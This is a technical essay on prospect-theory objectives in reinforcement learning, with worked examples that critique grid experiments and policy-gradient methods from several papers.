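The weighting function overweights probabilities below about 0.34 and underweights higher ones. Splitting an unlikely gamble into stages that each have a probability above 0.34 therefore makes the agent undervalue a gamble it would otherwise overvalue. Shortening a simulation's time step can split gambles this way, which changes the agent's attitude to risk even if its rewards stay the same.

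In the grids of Ramasubramanian and colleagues, each move succeeds with probability 0.9. Suppose a prize of 100 depends on ten such moves in a row, which gives a 35% chance of success. The prize is worth 34 to an agent that weights the probability of the whole return once. It is worth 3.3 to an agent that weights at every step, because ten weights of 0.71 are multiplied together. Similarly, if a disaster requires ten events that each have a probability of 0.9, its total weight is 0.36 when the agent weights once and 0.08 when it weights at every step. An agent that weights at every step could therefore neglect a disaster that follows a series of likely events.

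### Plans that survive their own execution

In return for this distortion, a step-by-step objective keeps the Bellman equation. With $s'$ as the random next state and $\beta$ as the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \mathbb{C}\bigl(r(s,a)+\beta V(s')\bigr).$$

An ordinary agent uses the expectation instead of $\mathbb{C}$, and its equation gives the exact expected return because averaging the averages at each stage gives the overall average. CPT-values lack this property, so the equation above defines a new objective rather than a way to compute the CPT-value of the whole return. But it lets an agent store one number per state or per action, whereas an agent that applies CPT to the whole return has to estimate the return's entire distribution.

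The equation also makes plans time consistent, meaning that the agent still prefers its plan when it reaches the decision. Suppose an agent that wins the first 10% draw can take a sure 25 instead of entering the second. At the start, a whole-return agent values taking the 25 at $0.186\times25=4.7$ and entering the second draw at 5.5, so it plans to enter. Once it has won the first draw, it values the second at 18.6 and would prefer the 25. It still enters if its policy was fixed in advance, but takes the 25 if it recalculates. The step-by-step agent compares 25 with 18.6 from the beginning and plans to take the 25.

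People seem to behave like the step-by-step agent in a case like this. Kahneman and Tversky described a game with a 25% chance of reaching a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. Respondents had to choose before the game began, and 78% chose the sure 3,000. When the same prospects were presented as single gambles, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Respondents apparently ignored the first stage of the game, which both options shared. This supports the idea that people evaluate a later choice on its own, but it does not show that they multiply distorted probabilities over dozens of steps.

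Probability weighting causes the inconsistency. Shi, Cui and Li's *Discrete-time behavioral portfolio selection under cumulative prospect theory* studies investment over several periods and describes its two models without probability weighting as time consistent. Those models maximise the expected value of an S-shaped utility function, and an expectation can be taken in stages as long as the reference point stays fixed.

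Lin's thesis, *Stochastic Systems with Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2013), gives conditions under which CPT-based criteria can be optimised with a Bellman equation. Some criteria lack the recursive structure that this method needs. The theorems cover fixed-length episodes and infinite-horizon discounted problems, and the worked examples include an organ transplant problem and a choice between entrepreneurship and an ordinary job.

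The optimisation is not easy even when the model is known. In *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures*, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2018) also required policies to satisfy logical constraints on the order of events. They had to approximate the weighting function by a difference of two convex functions, and their method guarantees only locally optimal solutions.

### When the starting estimates decide the answer

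An agent without a model has to learn values from experience. The standard method is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally. After each step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Under standard conditions, the estimates converge to the same correct values from any starting point.

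Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, examined what happens to this guarantee when an S-shaped curve $u$ distorts the estimated future. Their main version uses the update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\bigl[r(s,a)+\beta\,u\bigl(Q(s',a')\bigr)-Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size and $a'$ is the next action. (They also add a little noise to the next estimate, partly because their proofs need a smooth equation.) The update leaves the present reward undistorted and has no probability weighting, so it adopts only one part of CPT. In their simulations $u$ is a logistic curve, which is symmetric about its midpoint and therefore has no loss aversion either.

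Borkar and Chandak prove that the learning process converges from almost all starting points instead of cycling, though it may converge to different solutions. If two agents' estimates of the future differ by some amount, their update targets differ by at most $\beta$ times the slope of $u$ times that amount. When the slope is below $1/\beta$ everywhere, the gap shrinks and there is only one solution. When $u$ is steeper than that in the middle, there may be several.

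In a simplified version of one of their test problems, an agent receives a reward of 2 at every step, with $\beta=0.8$, so the ordinary value is 10. Suppose $u$ is close to 0 for low values and close to 10 for high ones, with a steep rise between. Then $Q=2+0.8\times0=2$ and $Q=2+0.8\times10=10$ are both solutions. An agent that starts with low estimates settles at 2 and one that starts with high estimates settles at 10, although both have the same experience.

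In randomly generated problems with 2 to 100 states, the learning process always ended at the highest or lowest solution. Borkar and Chandak had to construct a four-state problem by hand to get four stable solutions, and the process reached the middle ones only when it started very near them. The curve is fairly flat at both the highest and lowest solutions, so it shrinks the differences between futures. An agent at either solution should therefore pay less attention to the long-term consequences of its actions than an ordinary agent would.

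With the 1992 utility function, the step-by-step equation can give nonzero values even when there are no rewards. For $\beta=0.9$ and $\lambda=2.25$, the value must satisfy $V=\mathbb{C}(0.9V)$. Zero, the correct value, is a solution, but so are about 0.46 and about −397, since $2.25\times(0.9\times397)^{0.88}$ is about 397. The utility function is infinitely steep at zero, so repeated updates push any small error away from zero. A slightly negative initial estimate would end up near −397.

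This happens because a CPT-value is an amount of utility, and the equation feeds it back in as if it were an amount of reward. Converting each CPT-value into the sure amount that the agent finds equally good would remove the false solutions in this example, but the probability weights would still compound.

### The CPT-value of an action

Ramasubramanian and colleagues work with costs, which the agent minimises. They define the CPT-value of an action, which they call CPT-Q, as

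$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{C}\Bigl(c(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')\Bigr),$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost, $P$ gives the probabilities of the next state and $\pi$ those of the next action. They describe the aim as minimising a sum of CPT-values over time. The equation in fact nests them, because each $Q$ goes back into the CPT-value of the step before.

The definition averages over the next states $s'$ before applying the CPT-value, so probability weighting can only distort randomness in the immediate cost. If that cost depends only on the current cell of the grid, as the notation suggests, nothing random remains and the weighting has no effect. The learning algorithms describe a different agent, because they compute a separate total for each sampled next state and apply CPT weights to those totals, as in the step-by-step equation given earlier.

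Ramasubramanian and colleagues claim that the values converge because the equation is a contraction: applying it once to two different sets of values reduces the largest gap between them to at most $\beta$ times its size. Repeated application would then lead to a single solution. For expected cost, the contraction follows immediately, because adding $\varepsilon$ to every future value adds exactly $\beta\varepsilon$ to the present one. CPT-values don't have this property, so Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the utility functions are invertible and differentiable, with slopes that never increase. For the details of the proof, they refer to a 2018 paper by Lin, Jie and Marcus.

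These assumptions restrict how the slope changes but not how large it can be, and Borkar and Chandak's analysis shows that its size is what matters. For example, the utility $u^+(x)=2x$ has a constant slope on gains, but with $\beta=0.9$ it multiplies every gap by 1.8. The claim therefore requires an upper limit on the slope.

The grid experiments happen to meet such a limit. Their utility function is $x^{0.88}$, and its slope is at most 0.88 because every cost is at least 1. Each application therefore reduces gaps to at most 0.79 of their size. If the costs were treated as losses with the usual loss aversion of $\lambda=2.25$, the guarantee would no longer hold, because the slope would be low enough only for losses above about 123.

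Loss aversion would also greatly change the size of the values. A sure cost of 1 at every step, forever, has a discounted total of 10. Its step-by-step CPT-value has a magnitude of 3.5 with the functions in the experiments, and would have a magnitude of about 406 with $\lambda=2.25$. Although $\lambda$ cancels out of a single choice among losses, here it multiplies future costs again at every step, so it acts as a second discount factor that makes later costs count for more.

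### Two learning algorithms

CPT-SARSA adapts SARSA, a relative of Q-learning named after the state, action, reward, state and action in its update. At each step, it takes the chosen action many times from the same state. For each resulting next state, it adds the immediate cost to the discounted value of continuing. It then uses the estimator that ranks samples to turn these totals into one CPT-value, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards this value.

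CPT-Actor-Critic estimates $Q$ in the same way but stores the policy separately, as a preference for each action in each state. It updates a preference by comparing the action's $Q$ value with that of a fixed reference action. The printed rule raises the preference when the action's value is higher than the reference's. That would be right if $Q$ measured reward, but when $Q$ is a cost, it favours the higher-cost action. The reported agents mostly avoid obstacles, so the code used in the experiments presumably had the opposite sign.

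Repeating an action from the same state requires a simulator that can return to that state, or an environment where trying again is harmless. The routine also records which sampled next state gave the lowest total, and training continues from there. Even with only three attempts, the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of never making its intended move. Accidents still affect the CPT-value, but the agent almost never continues from one. Ordinary Q-learning takes each action once and continues from wherever it lands.

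### What happened in the grids

In both test environments, the agent starts at the bottom left and has to reach a goal at the top right. It moves left, right, up or down. The intended move happens with probability 0.9, and otherwise the agent slips to one of the other neighbouring cells. A free cell carries a penalty of 1. The smaller grid has one obstacle, with a penalty of 5, and the larger has four, with penalties of 10, 20, 30 and 40.

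A CPT agent has some reason to keep its distance from obstacles because it overweights the small chance of slipping into one. In a cell with four neighbours, the chance of slipping into a particular neighbour is 3.3%. The weighting function for gains, which the formula applies to positive costs, raises this to 10.7%. With linear utility, the risk of slipping into the obstacle with the highest cost would add 4.2 to the value of a move, compared with 1.3 for an agent that minimises expected cost.

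Ramasubramanian and colleagues generated 100 paths from each learned policy. In the smaller grid, the CPT agents avoided the obstacle on almost every path and sometimes paid more in total than the Q-learning agent. These are the average numbers of visits per path in the larger grid:

| Obstacle | Cost of a visit | Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
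| 2 | 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Q-learning agent's undiscounted cost from obstacles was about 491 per path, compared with 64 for CPT-Actor-Critic and 1.8 for CPT-SARSA. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also report that the CPT agents had a lower total cost than the Q-learning agent in most cases in this grid.

This result is suspicious because Q-learning was supposed to minimise expected cost. An agent with a different objective may take fewer risks, but it should not achieve a lower expected cost than a fully trained Q-learning agent. Discounting complicates the comparison slightly, because the policy with the lowest discounted cost need not have the lowest undiscounted total. With $\beta=0.9$, a cost that arrives 30 steps later counts for only 4% of its size.

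But discounting can't explain 30 visits to the first obstacle. Moving back and forth between free cells forever has a discounted cost of 10, and a single visit to that obstacle costs 10 immediately, before any later costs are added. A fully trained agent would never enter it on purpose, and CPT-SARSA's results show that an agent can reach the goal with hardly any accidents. Most likely the Q-learning agent had not finished learning, or it was still choosing some actions at random during the test. Ramasubramanian and colleagues do not report the number of training episodes or samples per step. If the algorithms trained for the same number of steps, the CPT agents saw many more transitions.

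The smaller grid looks more like a real trade-off between total cost and avoiding the obstacle, but even there the preference for a detour may have little to do with risk. Suppose there are no chance events, and one route takes 10 steps and crosses an obstacle of cost 5 at the fifth, while another takes 20 obstacle-free steps. For an ordinary agent with $\beta=0.9$, the obstacle adds 2.6 to the discounted cost of the short route and the extra steps add 2.3 to that of the long one, so the detour is only slightly better. Under the step-by-step CPT-value, the obstacle adds 0.54 and the extra steps add 0.07. A long detour adds little to the total because the curved utility is applied again at every step, which makes distant costs almost disappear even when nothing is uncertain.

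*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, a sequel by Rajabi, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2022), adds noise to the CPT-values so that an outsider who inspects them cannot tell similar rewards apart. Without the noise, its CPT agent hit the obstacle with the largest penalty 1.1 times per run, compared with 4.6 for an expected-reward agent, but hit the obstacle with the second-largest penalty more often, 4.3 times compared with 2.6.

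### Would a person move like this?

Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the CPT agents are better aligned with a human user who might be placed in the same environment, but they collected no data from human users. They argue that a person might take a longer route to avoid an obstacle, and that CPT describes how people make decisions. Other researchers ran experiments that put people and CPT-based robots in the same task.

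The agents also lack much of what CPT attributes to people. All costs are positive and the formula places them on one side of the reference point, so no decision mixes gains with losses. The utility functions also omit the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$. Loss aversion therefore plays no part in the results, although the paper introduces CPT as a model of people's tendency to view gains and losses differently.

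Even the paper's own example of human behaviour conflicts with its agents, which are meant to resemble human users. Ramasubramanian and colleagues compare a sure 500 with a 10% chance of 5,000, and write that people take the sure amount when these are gains and the gamble when they are losses. With the functions from their experiments, a CPT agent would do the opposite. It would gamble on the gain, because the gamble is worth 1.41 times as much as the sure amount, and accept the sure loss, because the gamble is 1.29 times as bad. The agent's choices agree with what Tversky and Kahneman found for probabilities of a tenth or less.

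Caution near danger is weak evidence of a CPT objective in any case. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) trained an ordinary Q-learning agent in environments where some states end the episode in catastrophe. Although its objective contained no prospect theory, the agent learned S-shaped values with a loss-aversion coefficient above 1, and it played safe in one region and took desperate gambles in another. After 500,000 training episodes, its values had correlations of 0.98 and 1.00 with the exact solution in the two main set-ups. An agent that maximises expected reward can therefore look loss-averse simply because its environment punishes some losses severely.

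A fairer version of the grid experiment would use the exact expected-cost solution as its baseline. The experimenter knows the transition probabilities and the grids are small, so a computer can find this solution directly, with no risk of an undertrained baseline. The learning agents should receive the same number of samples and continue from a randomly sampled next state. Each algorithm also needs several independent training runs, because 100 paths from a single policy don't show how much the learned policy varies between runs.

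Testing more agents could separate the possible causes of the detours. One agent could have curved utility without probability weighting, another could have probability weighting without curved utility, and a third could minimise CVaR. If the CVaR agent took the same detours, they would be evidence of caution in general rather than CPT in particular. For loss aversion to affect the agent's choices, the grid would need rewards as well as costs, and a reference point that some paths exceed and others fall below.

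Testing the claim about people would require human participants to cross the same grids for real stakes, after learning the slip probabilities in the same way as the agents. The grids should include layouts where the candidate objectives lead to different routes. Researchers could then fit each model to some of a person's routes and test its predictions on the rest. They could also use the data to check whether the whole-return or the step-by-step version fits people's routes better, which matters because the two versions assign a ten-move plan values of 34 and 3.3.

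## Policy gradients: why the best CPT policy may need memory and chance

Lepel and Barakat go back to the whole-return objective. It has no Bellman equation, so they improve the policy directly, as Prashanth and colleagues did with SPSA. SPSA compares only the CPT-values of whole batches of episodes, while Lepel and Barakat's method uses the actions the agent took to work out how the policy should change.

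The set of policies to search is also larger than usual. Over a fixed number of steps, an agent that maximises expected return needs only one action for each state and time. An agent that maximises a CPT-value may have to choose actions at random, remember how much reward it has collected, or both.

### Choosing at random

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between two options. Researchers call such a problem a bandit and its options arms. The safe arm pays 10. The risky arm pays 21 with probability 0.02 and 9 otherwise. With linear utility, a reference point of 0 and the 1992 weighting function for gains, the safe arm is worth 10 and the risky arm about 9.97. A policy that takes the risky arm three times in four is worth more than either:

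| Share of episodes with the risky arm | Chance of at least 10 | Chance of 21 | Average return | CPT-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 10% | 90.2% | 0.2% | 9.92 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 51.0% | 1.0% | 9.62 | 10.03 |
| 75% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 9.43 | 10.06 |
| 100% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 9.24 | 9.97 |

The agent always gets at least 9, so the CPT-value is 9, plus the weight of getting at least 10, plus 11 times the weight of getting 21. If an agent that always takes the risky arm switches to the safe arm in a quarter of episodes, its chance of 21 falls by a quarter, from 2% to 1.5%. The weight of that chance falls by only 15%, from 0.081 to 0.069, which lowers the CPT-value by 0.13. The weight of getting at least 10 rises from 0.081 to 0.299, which adds 0.22. The CPT-value rises overall because the agent keeps most of the weight on 21 and gets the safe amount much more often.

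Prashanth and colleagues had already named the search for a randomised policy as one of two challenges that CPT brings to reinforcement learning. Lepel and Barakat prove with an example that randomising can be necessary. One arm gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 1.5 or 0 with equal probability. The weighting function rises in a straight line to 0.5 at a probability of 0.1, then in a shallower straight line to 1. Always taking the first arm is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 1.08, but taking the second arm in 20% of episodes and the first in the rest is worth 1.19.

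They also trained agents on this kind of problem, with 100 runs for each batch size. As the batches grew, the learned policies approached the optimal 20%, and the error shrank roughly with the square root of the batch size. With small batches, the agents took the risky arm too often. This is consistent with the objective, which falls seven times as much for each percentage point below 20% as for each point above it.

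Only probability weighting can create this need for chance. Without it, the value of a mixture is the average of the values of the policies in it, so it can't exceed the best of them. Lepel and Barakat leave open which other weighting functions always allow an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it takes the same action whenever it has the same information. The formula for the CPT-value gives part of the answer. If the slope of $w^+$ never falls and the slope of $w^-$ never rises, the CPT-value of a mixture is at most the average of the CPT-values of its parts, so randomizing can't beat the best deterministic policy, though that policy may need memory. The weighting functions for CVaR meet these conditions, but the 1992 curves don't because they are steep at both ends and flatter in the middle.

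The mixture is worth 10.06 only to an agent that commits to the coin's result before the toss. If the agent recalculated after the coin selected the risky arm, it would again compare 9.97 for that arm with 10 for the safe arm, and switch to the safe arm. It is also unclear whether a person would want an assistant to decide by tossing a coin. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between prospects, but did not ask them to randomize between them.

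### Remembering the reward so far

To see why memory matters, suppose an agent first wins or loses 10 with equal probability. It then reaches the same state in either case and can stop or accept an even bet to win or lose another 10. With the 1992 parameters and a reference point of 0, its four deterministic policies have these values:

| Policy | Possible returns | CPT-value |
|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 10 (50%), −10 (50%) | −4.56 |
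| Bet only when ahead | 20 (25%), 0 (25%), −10 (50%) | −3.69 |
| Bet only when behind | 10 (50%), 0 (25%), −20 (25%) | −6.03 |
| Always bet | 20 (25%), 0 (50%), −20 (25%) | −5.16 |

An agent that sees only the current state can't tell whether it is ahead or behind. Its best policy is never to bet, and randomising doesn't improve on that. If the agent remembers its first reward, it can choose to bet only when it is ahead, which is worth 0.87 more than never betting.

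This policy bets when the agent is ahead, even though CPT usually makes people cautious then. It does so because the whole-return objective weighs probabilities from the start of the episode, where a return of 20 has a one-in-four chance. The weighting function inflates that chance to 0.29 and deflates the even chance of 10 to 0.42. It also inflates the one-in-four chance of losing 20, so the agent avoids the bet when it is behind. If the agent recalculated after the first step, the bet would again be an even chance, and the agent would stop when ahead and bet when behind. An expected-utility agent with the same utility function would do the same without recalculating, but it too would need to remember the first reward.

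An expected-utility agent can ignore past rewards if its utility function is linear or exponential. Lepel and Barakat cite a 2014 theorem by Bäuerle and Rieder showing that these are the only such functions among continuous increasing ones. With an exponential utility such as $1-e^{-x/2}$, the reward so far multiplies the exponential term of every option by the same factor, so the order of the options doesn't change. With probability weighting, even these utility functions no longer guarantee that the agent can ignore past rewards. In Lepel and Barakat's counterexample, the first step pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 2 or 0. With an exponential utility and the bent-line weighting function, the best policy without memory gambles 40% of the time and is worth 0.616. A policy that gambles 40% of the time after a first reward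 of 1, and never after a reward of 0, is worth 0.625.

Lepel and Barakat prove that the agent doesn't have to remember its full history, because the current state, the time and the accumulated reward are enough. A policy that uses only these three can replace any policy that uses the full history. In each situation, the new policy takes each action as often as the old one does on average over all the histories that lead to the same state at the same time with the same accumulated reward. For example, suppose two histories, with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, lead to the same situation, and the old policy takes action A after the first and action B after the second. The new policy then takes A with probability 0.75.

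The next state depends only on the current state and action, which also determine the reward added to the accumulated total. Both policies therefore reach each combination of state and accumulated reward equally often at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every later step. They end with the same distribution of returns, so they have the same CPT-value. The same argument works for any other objective that depends only on that distribution.

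The accumulated reward still makes the problem bigger. If every reward is a whole number from 0 to 10, the total can take 1,001 values after 100 steps, and an agent that stores its policy in a table needs separate entries for each. A neural network can take the total as one extra input, but in most of their experiments Lepel and Barakat gave the network only the current state, or that state plus one or more earlier ones. A few recent states don't generally determine the accumulated reward, so these agents may miss the best policy. In a small test built to show the difference, an agent with access to its accumulated reward outperformed one without it, except when the utility was exponential.

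### The gradient of a CPT-value

A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the objective fastest. REINFORCE, the classic version for expected return, finds the direction that would make each episode's actions more probable, multiplies it by the episode's return, and averages over episodes, so actions that precede high returns become more frequent.

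To adapt this to CPT, write $S(z)$ for the probability that the utility of an episode's gain exceeds $z$. The gains part of the CPT-value is the area under $w^+(S(z))$. A change in $\theta$ shifts $S(z)$ a little at every level $z$, and the slope of $w^+$ at $S(z)$ determines how much that shift matters. The probability of an episode is a product of probabilities from the environment and from the policy, and only those from the policy depend on $\theta$. The relative change in an episode's probability is therefore the sum of the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta$ over its actions. An episode contributes to $S(z)$ at every level below its own utility. Adding these contributions, and subtracting the corresponding terms for losses, gives the theorem of Lepel and Barakat:

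$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\phi(X)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|h_t)\Bigr],$$

$$\phi(x)=\int_0^{u^+(x)}(w^+)'\bigl(P(u^+(X')>z)\bigr)\,dz-\int_0^{u^-(x)}(w^-)'\bigl(P(u^-(X')>z)\bigr)\,dz .$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the CPT-value of the policy, $h_t$ is the information the policy uses to choose action $a_t$, and $X'$ is the return of another episode under the same policy. If probabilities are undistorted, both slopes are 1, so $\phi(x)$ is the utility of the return. If the utility is also linear, $\phi(x)$ is the return itself and the theorem reduces to the standard policy gradient theorem.

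The factor $\phi$ replaces each episode's return by its effect on the CPT-value, which depends on how the return ranks among the others. In the example with 10, 21 and 9, suppose that the agent takes the risky arm three times in four, and move the reference point to 9, which lowers every CPT-value by 9 and leaves the best policy unchanged. The chance of at least 10 is 26.5%, where $w^+$ has a slope of 0.56. The chance of 21 is 1.5%, where the slope is 2.55. The three returns then have these values:

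| Return | Gain over 9 | $\phi$ |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 21 | 12 | 28.6 |

REINFORCE would use the middle column, where the safe arm averages 1 and the risky arm 0.24, so it would push the agent towards the safe arm. In the last column, the safe arm averages 0.56 and the risky arm $0.02\times28.6=0.57$. These are almost equal, so the gradient is close to zero and the agent keeps mixing the two arms.

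These values change during training, because $\phi$ depends on the current distribution of returns. The algorithm therefore has to estimate it afresh at every update. It samples $m$ episodes to find out which actions led to which returns, and another $n$ episodes as a reference group. It sorts the gain utilities of the reference group as $Y_{(1)}\le\dots\le Y_{(n)}$ and sets $Y_{(0)}=0$. For an episode with gain utility $v$, let $k$ be the number of reference episodes whose gain utility is no higher than $v$. The estimate of its gains part is

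$$\widehat{\phi}^{+}=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}(w^+)'\bigl(\tfrac{n-j}{n}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(j+1)}-Y_{(j)}\bigr)+(w^+)'\bigl(\tfrac{n-k}{n}\bigr)\bigl(v-Y_{(k)}\bigr).$$

In effect, the algorithm splits the range from 0 to $v$ at the sorted utilities, multiplies the length of each interval by the slope of the weighting function there, and adds up the products. It does the same for losses and subtracts the result. It then multiplies the difference by the episode's sum of gradients, averages over the $m$ episodes and moves $\theta$ a small step in the direction of the average. The only extra work compared with REINFORCE is the sorting and the second batch. In practice, Lepel and Barakat used one batch for both purposes, although their analysis assumes two independent ones.

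### What the guarantees cover

As with SPSA, small batches bias the gradient estimate, so the batches must grow during training for the algorithm to converge exactly. But Lepel and Barakat's method doesn't divide the bias by a shrinking perturbation, so its batches can grow at any rate. The number of episodes needed for an accurate gradient also grows only logarithmically with the number of policy parameters.

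The algorithm converges to a set of stationary points, where the gradient is zero. To bring the gradient's norm below $\varepsilon$, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ updates, each with on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ episodes, for a total of about $\varepsilon^{-4}$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many episodes.

A stationary point need not be a good policy. In the example with 10, 21 and 9, the CPT-value has a local minimum where the agent takes the risky arm about 7% of the time. An agent that starts above that rate moves towards the best mixture, which is worth 10.06, but one that starts at 5% moves towards always taking the safe arm. Local optima also caused trouble in Lepel and Barakat's experiments. In a toy route-choice task, the route that was best on average was also a local optimum for the risk-averse objective.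 They added a bonus for random behaviour to help the agent escape, and on the larger of two grids they first trained it for a few steps with the ordinary objective.

The convergence results also require the slopes of the weighting functions to change at a limited rate. The usual curves violate this assumption at 0 and 1, where they are infinitely steep. The formula for $\widehat{\phi}^{+}$ always uses the slope at 1, because every reference episode lies at or above the bottom of the scale, and it uses the slope at 0 whenever an episode scores higher than every reference episode. A program that used the unmodified 1992 curve would therefore multiply by infinity at every update.

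Lepel and Barakat's remedy is to cut off a small piece of the curve at each end and stretch the rest to cover the interval from 0 to 1. This weakens the overweighting of small probabilities that distinguishes CPT. Cutting off 0.01 at each end of the curve for gains gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.030 instead of 0.055. Cutting off only 0.001 raises the weight to 0.046, but the curve then bends so sharply near the ends that the guarantee requires several hundred times as many reference episodes. Many of the experiments used weighting functions made of straight segments. The slopes of these functions jump where the segments meet, so the convergence results don't cover those experiments either.

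### A safe arm and a risky arm

To show how a CPT agent differs from others, Lepel and Barakat trained three agents on two bandits. In the first, the safe arm pays 2 and the risky arm pays 5 or 0 with equal probability. In the second, the same amounts are losses. One agent maximised its expected return, another an exponential utility that makes it averse to risk, and the third a CPT-value with an exponent of 0.6 and a loss-aversion coefficient of 2.5. Each trained for 1,000 episodes in batches of 10, with five independent runs. They learned these choices:

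| Agent | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Risky | Safe |
| Exponential utility | Safe | Safe |
| CPT | Safe | Risky |

Only the CPT agent switches from the safe choice to the risky one when gains become losses, and it uses the same parameters in both bandits. Lepel and Barakat call this switch the hallmark of prospect theory and write that expected utility can't reproduce both choices.

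However, the curvature of the utility function alone is enough to produce the switch. With an exponent of 0.6, a sure gain of 2 is worth $2^{0.6}=1.52$, and an even chance of 5 is worth $0.5\times5^{0.6}=1.31$ without probability weighting, so the agent takes the sure gain. For losses, the function multiplies both values by −2.5, giving −3.79 for the safe arm and −3.28 for the risky one, so the agent gambles. An expected-utility agent with the same S-shaped curve would make both choices. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an S-shaped utility curve centered on a reference point, but provides no evidence about probability weighting.

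The CPT agent may not have distorted probabilities at all. The main text describes a weighting function that underweights a probability of 0.5, but the coefficients in the appendix make sense only as pairs of slopes and intercepts, which give $w(p)=p$, a function that leaves probabilities unchanged.

With the 1992 parameters, the agent prefers the safe arm in both bandits. The switch occurs only if the weight of an even chance is below $(2/5)^{\alpha}$ for both gains and losses, where $\alpha$ is the exponent of the utility function. With $\alpha=0.6$ this limit is 0.577, so even an undistorted weight of 0.5 meets the condition. With $\alpha=0.88$ the limit is 0.446. The 1992 weight for gains, 0.421, is below it, but the weight for losses, 0.454, is slightly above.

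This comparison assumes that the agent must always pick the same arm. If it can randomise, its best policy among losses with the 1992 parameters is to gamble about one time in four, which is worth −4.08, compared with −4.14 for always taking the safe arm. Among gains, its best policy is always to take the safe arm, so the 1992 agent does become somewhat bolder among losses.

A policy gradient agent may not find these policies, because the gain bandit has two local optima, one at never gambling and one at always gambling. If the agent starts by gambling more than about 56% of the time, the exact gradient leads it to always gamble, which is worth 1.73, although the safe arm is worth 1.84. From 50%, the exact gradient leads to the safe arm, but it is so small at that point that noise from batches of 10 could easily push the agent past 56%.

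Distortion risk measures such as CVaR are the special case of CPT with linear utility and $w^-(p)=1-w^+(1-p)$. For this case, the theorem gives the gradient that Vijayan and Prashanth had already derived, although the two methods estimate it differently. On the same two bandits, a CPT agent can switch from safe to risky, but an agent using a distortion risk measure can't. With linear utility, the agent switches only if it gives a probability of 1/2 a weight below 0.4 for both gains and losses, but the equation above forces those two weights to add up to 1.

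A distortion risk measure can express extreme pessimism about rare losses combined with mild optimism about rare gains, although Lepel and Barakat use this attitude as an example of one it can't express. The equation ties the weight of a 1% chance of a loss to the weight of a 99% chance of a gain, but leaves the weight of a 1% chance of a gain free. For example, setting $w^-(0.01)=0.20$ and $w^-(0.99)=0.98$ gives a 1% chance of a loss a weight of 0.20 and a 1% chance of a gain a weight of 0.02.

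In longer tasks, the threat of a catastrophe can produce a similar switch without any CPT objective. Across the 495 parameter settings in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, the optimal policy near the catastrophe chose the safe action if the agent's position tended to improve over time, even though the risky action had the higher immediate expected value. If the position tended to worsen, the optimal policy chose the risky action, even though the safe one had the lower immediate expected loss. This can't explain the bandit results, since a bandit has only one step, but it means the switch is a poor test of an agent's objective in longer tasks.

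### Larger grids, a battery and a trading agent

The theoretical advantage over SPSA should matter more as the number of parameters grows. Lepel and Barakat compared the two methods on square grids with 3, 5 and 9 cells per side. The agent starts in a corner and receives a small penalty for each step until it reaches a diagonal line of exits. All exits have the same expected reward but differ in risk, and the central one is risk-free. The policy is a table with one entry for each action in each cell, so the number of entries rises from 36 to 324.

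Over ten runs, SPSA did worse as the grid grew, while the policy gradient method still performed well. Lepel and Barakat tuned the step sizes of both methods and ask readers to compare the trends rather than the absolute scores. The result agrees with the theory, although 324 parameters is very few by the standards of neural networks. SPSA also remains useful for problems that the new method doesn't cover. For example, the traffic-light objective of Jie and colleagues adds up the CPT-values of individual drivers' delays, but the theorem applies to the CPT-value of a single sum of rewards.

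In another grid, Lepel and Barakat tried to show the effect of inflating small probabilities. One cell gives a reward of 1,000,000 with probability 0.01 and −1,000 otherwise. The CPT agent was more inclined to enter it than an agent with an exponential utility. But the cell's average reward is +9,010, so an agent that maximises expected return should enter it too. A cell with a negative average reward would have been a better test, because only an agent that inflates the small probability, or seeks risk for some other reason, would enter it.

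Changing the weighting function had a clearer effect in a simulated home with solar panels and a battery. The agent decided how much electricity to buy or sell over 24 hours, at prices taken from a national electricity network. Lepel and Barakat used an undistorted (neutral) weighting function, a risk-averse one that emphasises bad outcomes and a risk-seeking one that emphasises good outcomes. The risk-averse agent kept its battery charged until late in the day, whereas the risk-seeking agent sold heavily when prices peaked in the afternoon and risked having to buy power back at night. In 10,000 test runs, the risk-averse policy had the mildest bad outcomes, the risk-seeking policy the best good outcomes and the neutral policy the highest average. This shows that the algorithm can handle continuous actions and that the weighting function changes the agent's behaviour. A distortion risk measure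 could produce the same kind of contrast, so the test does not depend on features particular to CPT.

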